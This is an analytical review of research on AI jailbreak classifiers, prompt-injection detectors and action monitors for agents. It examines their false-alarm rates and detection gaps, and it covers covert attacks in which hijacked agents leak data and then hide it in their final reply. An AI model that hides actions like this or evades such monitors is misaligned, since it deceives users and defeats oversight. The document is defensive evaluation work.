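Anthropic has published jailbreak results for its own filters together with refusals on real traffic and the computing they require. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check replies as the model writes them, so that the second can stop a reply partway through. The training examples came from a written "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden content, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

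The best-known results in the paper belong to two different systems.

| | Prototype | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | About 183 active participants, over 3,000 hours | Automated jailbreaks |
| Result | Nobody got all ten target questions answered in enough detail | Jailbreak success fell from 86% to under 5% |
| Refusals on Claude.ai | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without the classifiers |
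| Extra computing cost | Not reported with these results | 23.7% |

The prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attack but was unusable as a product. The later system was practical, but it covered only chemical weapons and hadn't faced the same human test. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of weapons, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

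The 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals was measured on 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the research, notes that the increase wasn't statistically significant. The true increase could be negligible or noticeably higher than 0.38 points.

The 86% starting point also depends on the test. Sharma and colleagues had removed jailbreaks that failed even against a model with no safety training. On a random sample of prompts from the human attackers, the ASR was about 14% without classifiers and 0.5% with the prototype's two classifiers.

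One participant seemed to have beaten the prototype completely, but this was because a software error let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply. A test of the classifier alone would have recorded a detection.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. Its classifier reads each reply together with the prompt, which makes coded language easier to recognise. To save money, a very cheap probe of the model's internal activity screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to the larger classifier.

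Attackers had to find a single method that worked on eight weapons-related questions. A "high-risk vulnerability" was a method that got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
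| Prompt and reply together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* includes a useful table that compares four options on security, false alarms and computing overhead. The final version's overhead is roughly 1%, down from 23.7%.

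The security gain is much less certain. If the final version were no better than the previous generation, attackers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The four systems also protected different models, and the questions and rewards for attackers changed. The table doesn't count the universal jailbreaks that expert attackers outside the bounty programme found for the two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

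The vulnerability rate measures how hard it is to discover a method, so it isn't an ASR either. An attacker who has found a method can use it again. The one method that beat the final version took 30 hours to find. The table also omits how many of the 198,000 attempts the classifiers flagged, which a developer would need to work out whether it could ban such an attacker before they found a working method.

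The 0.05% refusal rate is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.38%, although Anthropic describes the change as an 87% drop. The 0.38% was the increase in refused conversations, while the 0.05% is the share of individual queries refused, including any harmful ones. Cunningham and colleagues' table gives 0.073% for the previous generation, which makes the drop about a third. The final version refuses slightly more than the two-stage version but uses an eighth as much compute.

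*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported in July 2026 that a new classifier in Claude Fable 5 blocked the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls in over 99% of cases. A block rate for one known technique is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block new ones.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an additional layer that prompts the model after each reply to assess whether the conversation looks harmful. On Claude Fable 5, this layer flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. It takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

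The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it leaves out harmful conversations that both systems miss. The false positive rate is 20 times the refusal rate of the final Constitutional Classifiers, which is tolerable because this layer sends conversations for review after the reply instead of refusing them. If one conversation in a thousand were harmful, only about 7% of the layer's flags would be correct. Each assessment therefore includes a priority score so reviewers can start with the most serious cases.

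## Experiments on detectors that protect agents

The filters in the previous section mostly check what a user types and what the model replies. An agent needs protection from instructions that a third party can plant in what its tools return, such as bank records, calendar entries and product listings. Some detectors check that text, while others monitor the agent's actions. In experiments on these detectors, a good score on one benchmark has been a poor predictor of the score on another. Whether a detector tends to catch the attacks that work depends heavily on what it monitors.

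### False alarms on harmless tool outputs

To measure false alarms, a tester needs tool outputs that are certain to be harmless. AgentDojo includes the correct sequence of tool calls for each of its 97 user tasks. Liu made those calls in the simulated environment, with no model involved and no attack planted, and recorded the 339 harmless outputs. Liu used the same method to collect 1,533 from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents do customer service for a shop and an airline.

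For the attacks, Liu planted malicious text in the environment, repeated the same calls and counted any output that differed from its clean version as injected. An earlier attempt, which searched the outputs for the attacker's text, failed because AgentDojo changes the line breaks when it formats an output. The search therefore labelled every output containing one common attack as harmless, so the test would have counted correct flags as false alarms.

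Several of the fifteen detectors Liu tested often flagged ordinary outputs at their default thresholds. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs and gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a message that only confirmed a password change. Liu counts a task as stopped if the detector flags any of the task's outputs. The average task has 3.5 outputs, and PIGuard would have stopped 59.8% of the harmless tasks.

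A detector's false alarm rate on harmless emails and web pages is a poor guide to its rate on agent benchmarks. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails and 0.5% of web pages, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's. Ranking detectors by false alarm rate gave a roughly similar order on the two agent benchmarks, with a Kendall's τ of 0.67 (1 means identical rankings, and around 0 means unrelated ones).

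The layout of an output also affects the false-positive rate (FPR). Removing the field names from AgentDojo outputs that contained no attack text cut PIGuard's FPR from 20.0% to 6.7%. Another detector, Sheltron, accepts a label for the source of a text. It flagged 85.6% of τ-bench's harmless outputs when they had a generic label and 4.4% when they were labeled as tool results. Both benchmarks use tidy synthetic records, so the rates could be quite different on a real company's web pages and documents.

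### Detection rates on three benchmarks

Liu measured detection on AgentDojo, on τ-bench and on BIPIA, a collection of injections in emails, tables and answers to programming questions. τ-bench has no attacks, so Liu planted some in product names, which a seller on an online marketplace could plausibly write. The table shows six of the detectors, with the share of injections each caught at a 1% FPR.

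| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench | Harmless AgentDojo tasks stopped at default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 59.8% |
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 69.1% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 17.5% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 28.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 2.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

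PIGuard ranks first on BIPIA but thirteenth of fifteen on AgentDojo, so a firm that chose its detector by BIPIA scores would get one that misses nearly every AgentDojo injection at this FPR. The rankings on these two benchmarks are almost uncorrelated (Kendall's τ of 0.01), and the rankings on the two agent benchmarks are only weakly correlated (0.28).

At its default threshold, PIGuard catches 73.1% of the AgentDojo injections. But some harmless outputs, like the password message, score as high as the attacks. Lowering the FPR to 1% requires raising the threshold above nearly all of those outputs, which also puts it above nearly all of the attacks.

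The AgentDojo percentages are less precise than they look. Liu set each threshold on 585 harmless outputs, but the paper's counts imply that these are 195 distinct outputs, each counted three times, once per attack template. One percent of 195 is about two, so a couple of unusual outputs can determine a detector's score. PIGuard's poor result is still clear, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.0% to 4.4%.

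Liu also used two general-purpose models as detectors. Each received the user's request and one tool output, and had to flag the output if it was meant to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. They detected between 54% and 78% of injections on the agent benchmarks, but at most 15% on BIPIA. The confidence interval for one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, is wide on AgentDojo (26.6% to 75.2%) because a few harmless outputs received high scores.

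The two models' low scores on BIPIA may partly reflect the instructions they were given, which focused on unrequested actions and tasks. Many BIPIA injections only change the form of the answer, for example by reversing its text. Liu tried only one set of instructions, so we don't know how much changing them would have helped.

Liu never gave the injected outputs to an agent, so the study can't tell us how many of the missed injections would have worked.

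### Why the form of the training data matters

PIGuard probably does well on BIPIA because its developers trained it on 1,116 BIPIA inputs. Liu controlled for this by testing only on attacks from BIPIA's test half, none of which appear word for word in the training data. PIGuard's detection rate fell only from 97.9% to 95.1%. The new attacks came from the same source as the old ones and appeared in the same kinds of emails and tables, so the inputs as a whole still resembled the training data.

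Training on an attack's wording didn't seem to help PIGuard detect that attack when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short standalone prompts. Inside τ-bench's tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the injections that used those 53 attacks and 55.8% of the injections that used the other nine. However, nine attacks are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

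Horizon-Labs, by contrast, was trained on documents and tool responses with planted instructions, and it came first on both agent benchmarks. Liu searched the five agent-related sources in its training data, which contain these examples, and found no attacks from any of the three benchmarks.

Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training data. The evidence fits this, but Liu could inspect the training data of only two detectors, which also differ in other ways. Prismor's developers trained it on standalone prompts, yet it caught 72.2% of AgentDojo's injections. Liu attributes this to AgentDojo's attacks being blunt commands to the model, which look much like direct injections even inside a tool output. The form of the attack therefore matters as well as the form of the text around it.

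*PIDS-Bench* found a similar pattern in false alarms, using prompts instead of tool outputs. Its most accurate detector flagged 31.4% of harmless public prompts on security and related topics, and 48.1% of similar prompts that the researchers had written. They then added 419 harmless examples in their own style to the training data. The FPR fell to 0.1% on their own prompts but only to 31.0% on the public ones, so testing on their own prompts alone would have wrongly suggested that the problem was solved.

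The language of a prompt can have the same effect. Rassul and Rashid found that ProtectAI-v2 flagged 97.6% of attacks written in Kurdish, but it also flagged 97.5% of harmless Kurdish prompts, so it barely distinguished between them. In English, it flagged 2.1% of harmless prompts.

### Precision when attacks are rare

Jacob and colleagues argued in early 2025 that detectors need very low false-positive rates (FPRs), because nearly all real inputs are harmless. Their own detector, PromptShield, had an AUC of 0.998, close to the maximum of 1. The table shows its detection rate at four fixed FPRs, along with its precision at each, calculated with the earlier formula and assuming that one input in a thousand is an attack.

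| FPR | Attacks caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 9% |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 40% |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 49% |

Even at the strictest setting, about half the alerts would be false, and the detector would miss more than half the attacks.

As in the earlier comparison, a detector with a high AUC can still miss many attacks at a low FPR. A version of PromptShield trained on 1,000 examples instead of 20,000 still had an AUC of 0.981, but caught only 28.1% of attacks at an FPR of 0.1%. Jacob and colleagues excluded tool calls from their study, so these figures are better evidence for their argument about low FPRs than for how the detector would perform on agents.

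The most accurate detector in *PIDS-Bench* had an F1 score of 0.988 on ordinary test prompts, about half of which were attacks. F1 combines precision and the true-positive rate. As described earlier, this detector's precision falls from 89% to 7% as attacks go from one input in ten to one in a thousand.

These precision figures assume ordinary harmless prompts. The detector's FPR was 31.4% on the security-related prompts from public collections. If all harmless traffic looked like these prompts, only about one alert in 315 would be real at the lowest attack rate, even if the detector caught every attack. A different threshold wouldn't help much, because the detector gave about a third of these prompts a score of at least 0.9.

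Abbasi and colleagues ran a similar test on detectors that review the record of a finished agent session. One detector used the tools the agent had called and simple features of its behaviour, such as the number of steps. On AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent sessions, it had an AUC of 0.879, which means it would score a randomly chosen hijacked session above a randomly chosen harmless one about 88% of the time.

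At the threshold set on the training data, the detector flagged 77.1% of hijacked sessions and 19.2% of harmless ones. If 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise about 12 false alerts for every real one, a precision of 0.076.

Precision also depended on which harmless sessions were in the test. About 27% of them were "hard negatives", meaning they were difficult to tell from attacks. The detector flagged 38.7% of these but only 11.8% of the other harmless sessions. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.117 if none of the harmless sessions were hard negatives and 0.039 if all of them were. Researchers could therefore triple the reported precision by changing only the mix of harmless sessions.

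Another detector in the study, based on word frequencies, had an AUROC of 0.999 and flagged no harmless sessions. It had apparently learned patterns left by how the dataset was made. For example, the number "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary harmless sessions used for training but under 5% of hijacked ones. When Abbasi and colleagues tested this detector on AgentDojo, its AUROC was 0.520, where guessing would score 0.5. None of the five detectors they trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo.

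Giving an agent new tools can also make a detector raise more false alarms. When the researchers hid all the tool names that the first detector knew from training, its FPR rose from 19.2% to 65.7%. A firm that adds tools to its mail assistant would need to measure the FPR again.

### Matching success and detection attack by attack

These detection rates don't show whether the missed attacks would have worked. Biswas tested this by giving the same injections to the detectors and to undefended models. The test used 210 injections, each placed at the end of an email or table that the model had to summarise. Sixty were meant to insert scams or misinformation into the summary, and the other 150 were meant to change its form, for example by replacing words with emoji or translating it.

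The table gives results for the target model Qwen2.5-7B, on which 41% of all injections worked. The two Prompt-Guard-2 detectors are the larger and smaller versions of Meta's model. The share of injections missed comes from adding up the paper's counts.

| Detector | Harmless documents flagged | Injections missed | Success rate of missed injections | Success rate of caught injections | Undetected success rate |
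|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 40% | 68% | 38% | 46% | 26% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger | 15% | 56% | 44% | 37% | 25% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller | 3% | 95% | 42% | 27% | 40% |

For the first two detectors, missed injections succeeded about as often as caught ones. Across the two target models Biswas used, 38% to 44% of missed injections succeeded (39% to 44% in the paper's text), compared with 37% to 46% of caught ones. The smaller Prompt-Guard-2 caught only 11 injections, of which three (27%) succeeded, too small a sample to show much.

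The measured rates of undetected success are close to what we would see if success and detection were independent. Multiplying the attack success rate (ASR) by the share of injections missed gives 28% for ProtectAI-v2 and 23% for the larger Prompt-Guard-2, within about two percentage points of the measured rates. The same calculation was off by a factor of seven for Rassul and Rashid's detector.

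The difference makes sense because ProtectAI-v2 scores the text before the target model reads it, so the score can't depend on what the model then does. Detection and attack success would still be linked if suspicious wording also made an injection more or less likely to succeed, but in this test the wording apparently had little effect on success.

Once false alarms are counted, ProtectAI-v2 looks no better than flagging documents at random. It cut undetected attack success from 41% to 26% but flagged 40% of harmless documents, and randomly flagging 40% of all documents would have cut it to about 25%. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 did provide real protection, leaving less undetected success than the roughly 35% expected from random flagging at its 15% false positive rate.

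ProtectAI-v2 still performs poorly with a higher threshold. When Biswas set the threshold so that the detector flagged only 1% of the harmless documents, it missed at least 98% of the injections, and nearly all of the 41% that worked would have gone undetected. Liu reports a similarly low detection rate of 0.7% for the same detector on BIPIA.

#### How far the result generalises

Biswas infers from overlapping confidence intervals that the detectors don't selectively stop the more effective attacks, but overlapping intervals can't show that two rates are equal. For ProtectAI-v2 on the 7B model, a rough 95% interval for the difference includes anything from caught injections being 22 percentage points more likely to work to 6 points less likely.

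The result may also depend on the mix of attacks. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 caught 78% of the injections with scams or misinformation, but only 31% of those that changed the form of the summary. In a smaller sample tested on a 3B model, these two groups had similar average success rates, 42% and 37%. If one group had succeeded much more often than the other, success and detection would have been linked.

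Both target models were small, and neither had tools to misuse. Getting an assistant to send a payroll file is harder than getting it to add emoji to a summary, and might take blunter instructions that are also easier to detect. The link between attack success and detection could also change if the attacker adapts. When Biswas had a model reword injections to evade the detectors, the injections' success rate fell from 38.5% to between 15% and 20%.

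Biswas also found that the detectors gave very low scores to the attacks they missed, which is why the paper is titled *Confidently Wrong*. Biswas measures the severity of a detector's misses as the average of 1 − p over the missed attacks, where p is the attack probability the detector assigned. Severity was at least 0.99 in every test with enough misses to measure it. Low thresholds partly explain this, since a detector with a threshold of 0.004 can only miss attacks that score below 0.004, so its severity must be above 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this, but found that the missed attacks typically scored well below the threshold. A firm that had a person review only borderline cases would therefore still let most of them through.

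### Detectors that watch the agent's actions

Success and detection are much more closely linked when a detector monitors the agent's actions. AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta, gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions, but not the planted text, and prompts it to judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck on recorded AgentDojo sessions, with Llama 3.3 70B as the language model. It flagged 90.0% of the 2,294 successful attacks but only 21.2% of the 4,987 failed ones.

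From these figures we calculate that attacks succeeded in 32% of the attacked sessions and that the monitor flagged 43% of those sessions. If success and detection were independent, 18% of attacked sessions would have had an undetected successful attack, but only about 3% did. These percentages describe only this collection. It leaves out sessions with fewer than two tool calls, and one older OpenAI model accounts for 81% of its successful attacks.

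When the monitor doesn't flag a failed attack, though, the IT staff don't learn that anyone tried. A detector that scanned the email might have alerted them.

Detectors that watch actions still raise false alarms. AlignmentCheck also flagged 17.3% of harmless AgentDojo sessions, so its precision would be 0.096 if 2% of sessions were successful attacks. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the language model, it flagged 3.8% of them, which would raise the precision to 0.320. On AgentDrift, though, the Claude version's precision would be only 0.054.

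### What AgentShield's results leave out

Rassul and Rashid's paper on AgentShield, their trap-based detector, is one of the more complete reports on a detector for agents. It gives the ASR, the detection rate over all attempts and over successful ones, and a false-alarm test in which the detector raised no alarms in 485 harmless runs.

The paper doesn't report how many attacks succeeded without an alarm, so the earlier figure of 12 for GPT-4o-mini comes from subtraction. A table of flagged and unflagged successes and failures for each model would have included this number and made the paper's conflicting success counts obvious.

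The false-alarm result also combines traps that are not equally likely to raise false alarms. AgentShield gives the agent fake tools, plants fake credentials and checks each action against a list of approved recipients, accounts and web addresses. The fake tools are the least likely to raise false alarms, but on GPT-4o-mini they triggered only 15 times, compared with 120 times for the approved-list check.

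How often the list of approved recipients causes false alarms depends on how complete it is. In a benchmark with fixed tasks, researchers can approve every legitimate recipient in advance. The office manager probably writes to new people every week, and each new address could set off an alarm. She can therefore learn little about how often she would get false alarms from the benchmark, where the list set off none in 485 runs.

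The paper also doesn't report whether the alarms came before the harmful actions, so it is unclear how much damage they could have prevented. AgentShield checks each action before the tool runs, so blocking flagged actions could have cut the number of successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini from 129 to 12 if each alarm came before the harmful action. But if the agent sent the payroll file and only later used a fake tool, the run would count as detected even though the alarm came too late to stop the file from being sent.

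The share of successful attacks that AgentShield catches also depends on which attacks are in the test. Rassul and Rashid say an attack using only approved tools and recipients would get past all three kinds of trap. For example, AgentShield wouldn't detect an attack in which a stranger persuaded the assistant to send the payroll file to a colleague who is on the approved list but shouldn't see the file.

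## Attacks hidden from the user

Any alerts from the detectors in the previous section go to the operator. A user like the office manager normally relies on her assistant's final reply to learn what it did, and that reply may show no sign of a successful attack.

### Covert and overt success

As described earlier, Lee and colleagues call a success covert or overt depending on whether the final reply reveals it. They report each kind as a share of all attempts, the covert success rate (CSR) and the overt success rate (OSR), which together make up the attack success rate (ASR):

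ASR = CSR + OSR

The evaluation covered five attacks against four models on AgentDojo, using 949 combinations of a user task and an injected task. The table shows three pairs of attacks with similar attack success rates. The Task Shield defence checks whether each action serves the user's request.

| Model and defence | Attack | ASR | CSR | OSR | Share of successes that were covert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
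| LLaMA-3.3-70B, none | ChatInject | 32.1% | 2.6% | 29.5% | 8% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B, none | ICoA | 32.5% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B, Task Shield | ChatInject | 5.4% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 4% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B, Task Shield | ICoA | 5.2% | 4.1% | 1.1% | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini, none | ChatInject | 17.5% | 1.5% | 16.0% | 8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, none | Important message | 19.6% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 50% |

The two attacks in each pair have nearly equal ASRs, so reporting only the ASR would hide how much they differ in hidden successes. In the first pair, ICoA had about 226 hidden successes and ChatInject about 25. Lee and colleagues designed ICoA to produce hidden successes, but the two older attacks in the last pair also differ in this way.

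The ranking can also reverse when only covert successes count. On 544 cases from InjecAgent, another benchmark, ChatInject had a higher ASR than ICoA (46.0% against 39.2%), but none of its successes were covert, while ICoA's CSR was 29.6%.

The researchers checked GPT-4o, the language model that judged the replies, by having people label 500 successful runs, 100 for each attack. GPT-4o classed 198 runs as covert and the people classed 201 as covert, and the counts differed by at most one for each attack. The counts could be this close despite disagreements about individual runs only if those disagreements nearly cancelled out for all five attacks. The judge is probably reliable enough for differences as large as those in the table.

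The overall CSR depends on the mix of tasks. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, ICoA's CSR was 90% for Slack tasks, 29% for banking tasks and 25% for office tasks. Office tasks make up 560 of the 949 pairs. Lee and colleagues suggest that banking actions often produce a confirmation, which the agent passes on to the user.

All four models date from 2024 or 2025. Shaw ran the same check on a newer OpenAI model, and only one of 43 attacks succeeded. In that run, the agent leaked the data and reported only that it had finished the user's task. One case can't establish a rate, but it shows that a model can resist nearly every attack and still hide a successful one from the user.

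### Why resuming the user's task hides the attack

An agent repeatedly chooses an action and reads the result. The user sees only the message at the end, which tends to describe whatever the agent did last. If the mail assistant forwards the payroll file and then stops, its reply will probably mention the forwarding, but if it then goes back to summarising the morning's messages, its reply will probably be the summary. The reply can leave out the forwarding even if the model isn't trying to deceive the office manager.

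Lee and colleagues examined 2,087 successful runs of the older attacks. The agent went back to the user's task after the injected action in 68% of the covert runs, while 71% of the overt runs ended at the injected action. Nearly a third of the runs in each group did the opposite, so the order of events only partly explains whether a run was covert.

An experiment gives stronger evidence that the order matters. The researchers changed ChatInject so that agents more often resumed the user's task. On LLaMA-3.3-70B, the attack's ASR rose only from 32.1% to 37.5%, while its CSR rose from 2.6% to 26.3%.

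The same mechanism may explain why one defence reduced ICoA's ASR much more than its CSR on GPT-4o-mini. The ASR fell from 38.5% to 18.2%, but the CSR fell only from 17.9% to 15.6%, so most of the attacks the defence stopped were ones the user would have been told about. The defence repeats the user's request after every tool output to keep the agent on its task, which plausibly sends the agent back to that request even after an injection has worked. The covert share of successes rose on three of the four models and stayed about the same on LLaMA-3.3-70B.

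A defence can also help the user without lowering ASR. On Qwen3-235B, a warning to ignore instructions in tool outputs left ICoA's ASR almost unchanged, at 56.9% compared with 55.4% without it. But the CSR fell from 36.0% to 21.0%, because the replies revealed far more of the successful attacks. This helps if the user can still undo the damage, for instance by changing a password, but is of little use once the payroll file has gone.

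### A competition that usually required concealment

Dziemian and colleagues describe the largest test of concealment, a public competition hosted by the AI security company Gray Swan. It had 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios, though the reported results leave out four pilot scenarios. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Across all models, the success rate was 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Participants could avoid submitting obvious failures, so the 12.8% partly measures how well they judged their own attacks.

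A model's attack success rate (ASR) varies widely with the denominator. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, but at least one succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). The organisers later replayed 2,679 attacks that had already succeeded against at least one model, and 2.5% of them worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest ASR in the competition, but in the replay more attacks worked on Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) than on Gemini 2.5 Pro (45%).

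#### How the judges scored a reply

In most scenarios, an attack had to pass both a program's check of the action and a language model's check of the reply. The language model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, and every score had to exceed 7. Dziemian and colleagues chose this threshold based on experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. A different threshold would have changed every model's ASR, possibly by different amounts. It is also unclear whether a score of exactly 7 passes, because the published scoring guides describe it as a success but the stated rule requires a higher score.

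The reply check excluded a large share of harmful actions from the ASR, and the share varied by model. The paper gives the action rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Claude models, dividing the ASR by the share of harmful actions that passed the reply check gives a rough estimate of the action rate.

| Model | Harmful action taken | Share of those that also passed the reply check | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
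| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 16% | about 53% | 8.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 3% | 42% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 3% | 37% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 2% | 24% | 0.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was 17 times as vulnerable as Claude Opus 4.5 by reported ASR, but only about eight times as vulnerable by harmful actions alone. Comparing Claude Opus 4.5's 0.5% in the competition with an ordinary ASR from AgentDojo would therefore understate its vulnerability, and by a larger factor than for Gemini.

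The action rates in the table aren't ordinary ASRs either, because participants were trying to satisfy both checks. If they had needed only the harmful action, they might have chosen other attacks and succeeded more often. The overall rate also mixes definitions, because seven of the 41 scenarios used only the action check and two used only the reply check.

The competition's ASR also differs from CSR. In one published scoring guide, the concealment criterion is whether the agent shows awareness that the instruction was malicious. A reply could score highly by openly presenting the harmful command as a helpful extra step. Lee and colleagues would probably class that reply as overt, since it tells the user about an action she didn't request. Under another criterion, a reply earns points for giving a false justification, which also requires mentioning the action. The competition therefore measured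 whether the agent kept the user from suspecting an attack, which can involve telling her what it did.

#### Uneven effort

Participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, and the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 19,600. More attempts can raise the success rate per attempt by giving people time to find a method they can reuse. One participant contributed a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If a few such people concentrated on one model, its attack success rate would rise.

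As a precaution, the organisers hid the models' names and showed the models in a different order to each participant. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and the number of attackers had no clear relation to the ASR. Uneven effort is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap between ASRs of 0.5% and 8.5%, but it could easily account for the gap between 1.0% and 1.3%. Coverage was also uneven. Three models skipped the computer-use scenarios because they could not process images, and GPT-5.1 joined only for the last part.

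None of the rates estimates how often attacks succeed in real use, because the test was harder on the models than most real attacks would be. The attackers saw the conversation in advance and knew which action to aim for, and the organisers asked companies to switch off any filters around their models.

### Invisible in the reply, plain in the network records

In the experiment by Lan and colleagues described earlier, a web page got an agent to send secret data to the attacker's server, and 95% of the successful attacks ended with a harmless-looking reply. The researchers counted an attack as successful only when a request reached the server, so every one of these leaks left a trace, although the paper's subtitle describes agents that leak "without a trace".

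A firm can't read the attacker's server, but its own network records could show the requests sent there. In one test of 30 runs, Lan and colleagues let the agent contact only a short list of approved addresses. The agent tried to reach the attacker in every run, and the list blocked every request. An operator who logged the blocks would have had a warning in every run. This is close to a best case, since the researchers picked an address that was plainly not on the list. Real attackers can send data through a legitimate website, and a firm whose agent has to browse freely can't keep the list short.

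What someone can detect in a network record also depends on what they look for. When the attack sent the secret whole, the first request contained sensitive data in 97% of runs. When it split the secret into fragments, that share fell to 26%, although requests still reached the attacker in about 77% of runs. The 26% is uncertain because it comes from the leak figures with the error described earlier. A filter that checks each request separately for secrets would miss many leaks that a check on the destination would catch.

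The same attack can therefore be almost perfectly hidden from a person who reads the replies, partly hidden from a filter that inspects single requests, and obvious to somebody who knows every address the agent should contact. Researchers have to state which observer a stealth figure applies to, and the 95% applies only to a person reading the replies. It also comes from one small model with the secret placed directly in its working text, so it is weak evidence of how often larger agents leak.

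The agent's own log can be incomplete. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola et al., 2026) ran agents in an isolated environment and recorded the files, programs and network connections used by the agent and everything it started. If an agent runs a script that reads a user's private keys and uploads them, the agent's log contains only the command that ran the script. The system's records also contain the files the script opened and the address it contacted.

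Their detection rules flagged four of five categories of attack and raised no alerts in 50 harmless runs. With so few runs, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 7%. The four-of-five figure counts categories, so it isn't a detection rate for individual attacks. Among tasks where the agent passed every test in three separate runs, they also found activity unrelated to the task in 18%, with no attacker involved. This suggests why reading such records is hard, since anyone searching them for signs of an attack would have to sort through that activity too.

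### Does a silent reply mean that the user won't notice?

CSR measures what the final reply contains, while the word "covert" suggests that the person reading it doesn't notice the attack. A user can notice an attack that CSR counts as covert, or miss one that it doesn't count.

Users can see the effect of an attack in a reply without recognising it as an attack. In one example that Lee and colleagues publish, the injected task was to make a travel agent recommend a particular hotel. The agent added the recommendation to its reply, so the example counts as overt. The traveller would see the recommendation but would have no reason to think that an outsider had written it.

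A user may also notice an attack that the reply leaves out, because her own task goes wrong. Qwen3-235B completed 90% of the user tasks without an attack, but only 35% under ICoA. However, a failed task is only weak evidence of an attack, because agents also fail for ordinary reasons. LLaMA-3.3-70B failed about half the tasks without an attack.

An attack's later consequences can also reveal it. An unexpected payment appears on a bank statement, and a changed password locks the user out, but a copied payroll file may have no visible effect until somebody misuses it. These attacks would all count equally towards the CSR, although users might notice the first two within days. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their tests end after one exchange and that users in a longer conversation might discover the attack.

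Many agents also show a log of their actions. Dziemian and colleagues argue that these logs are too long and complicated for people to check in practice, so they judged the final reply instead. Their argument is plausible, but they didn't test it.

#### People checking an agent's work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence from a study of 36 people supervising a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants could read the code, run it and question the agent, and the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of these 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

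These were programming errors rather than attacks, and a subtle error in code may be harder to spot than an email to a strange address. But the participants knew that checking was part of their job, whereas the office manager uses an assistant to avoid reading her mail. The study's clearest lesson for attacks is that a user's confidence is poor evidence that nothing went wrong.

Feedback may have helped participants fix more defects. After the first three tasks, they saw how their solutions had actually performed, and the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could explain some of the increase. The victim of a covert attack gets no such feedback to learn from.

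#### People working with a compromised agent

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recruited 303 people online to do realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, booking travel or answering email, with agents that the researchers had compromised. Afterwards they asked participants whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

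With only a general warning at the start, 8.6% of people said they had noticed something odd. With a reminder beside every reply, 20.0% did. A third group had to acknowledge an alert before continuing whenever the agent's output was suspicious, but only 25.0% of them said they had noticed anything odd. Far fewer people could correctly describe the attack (2.7% under the general warning).

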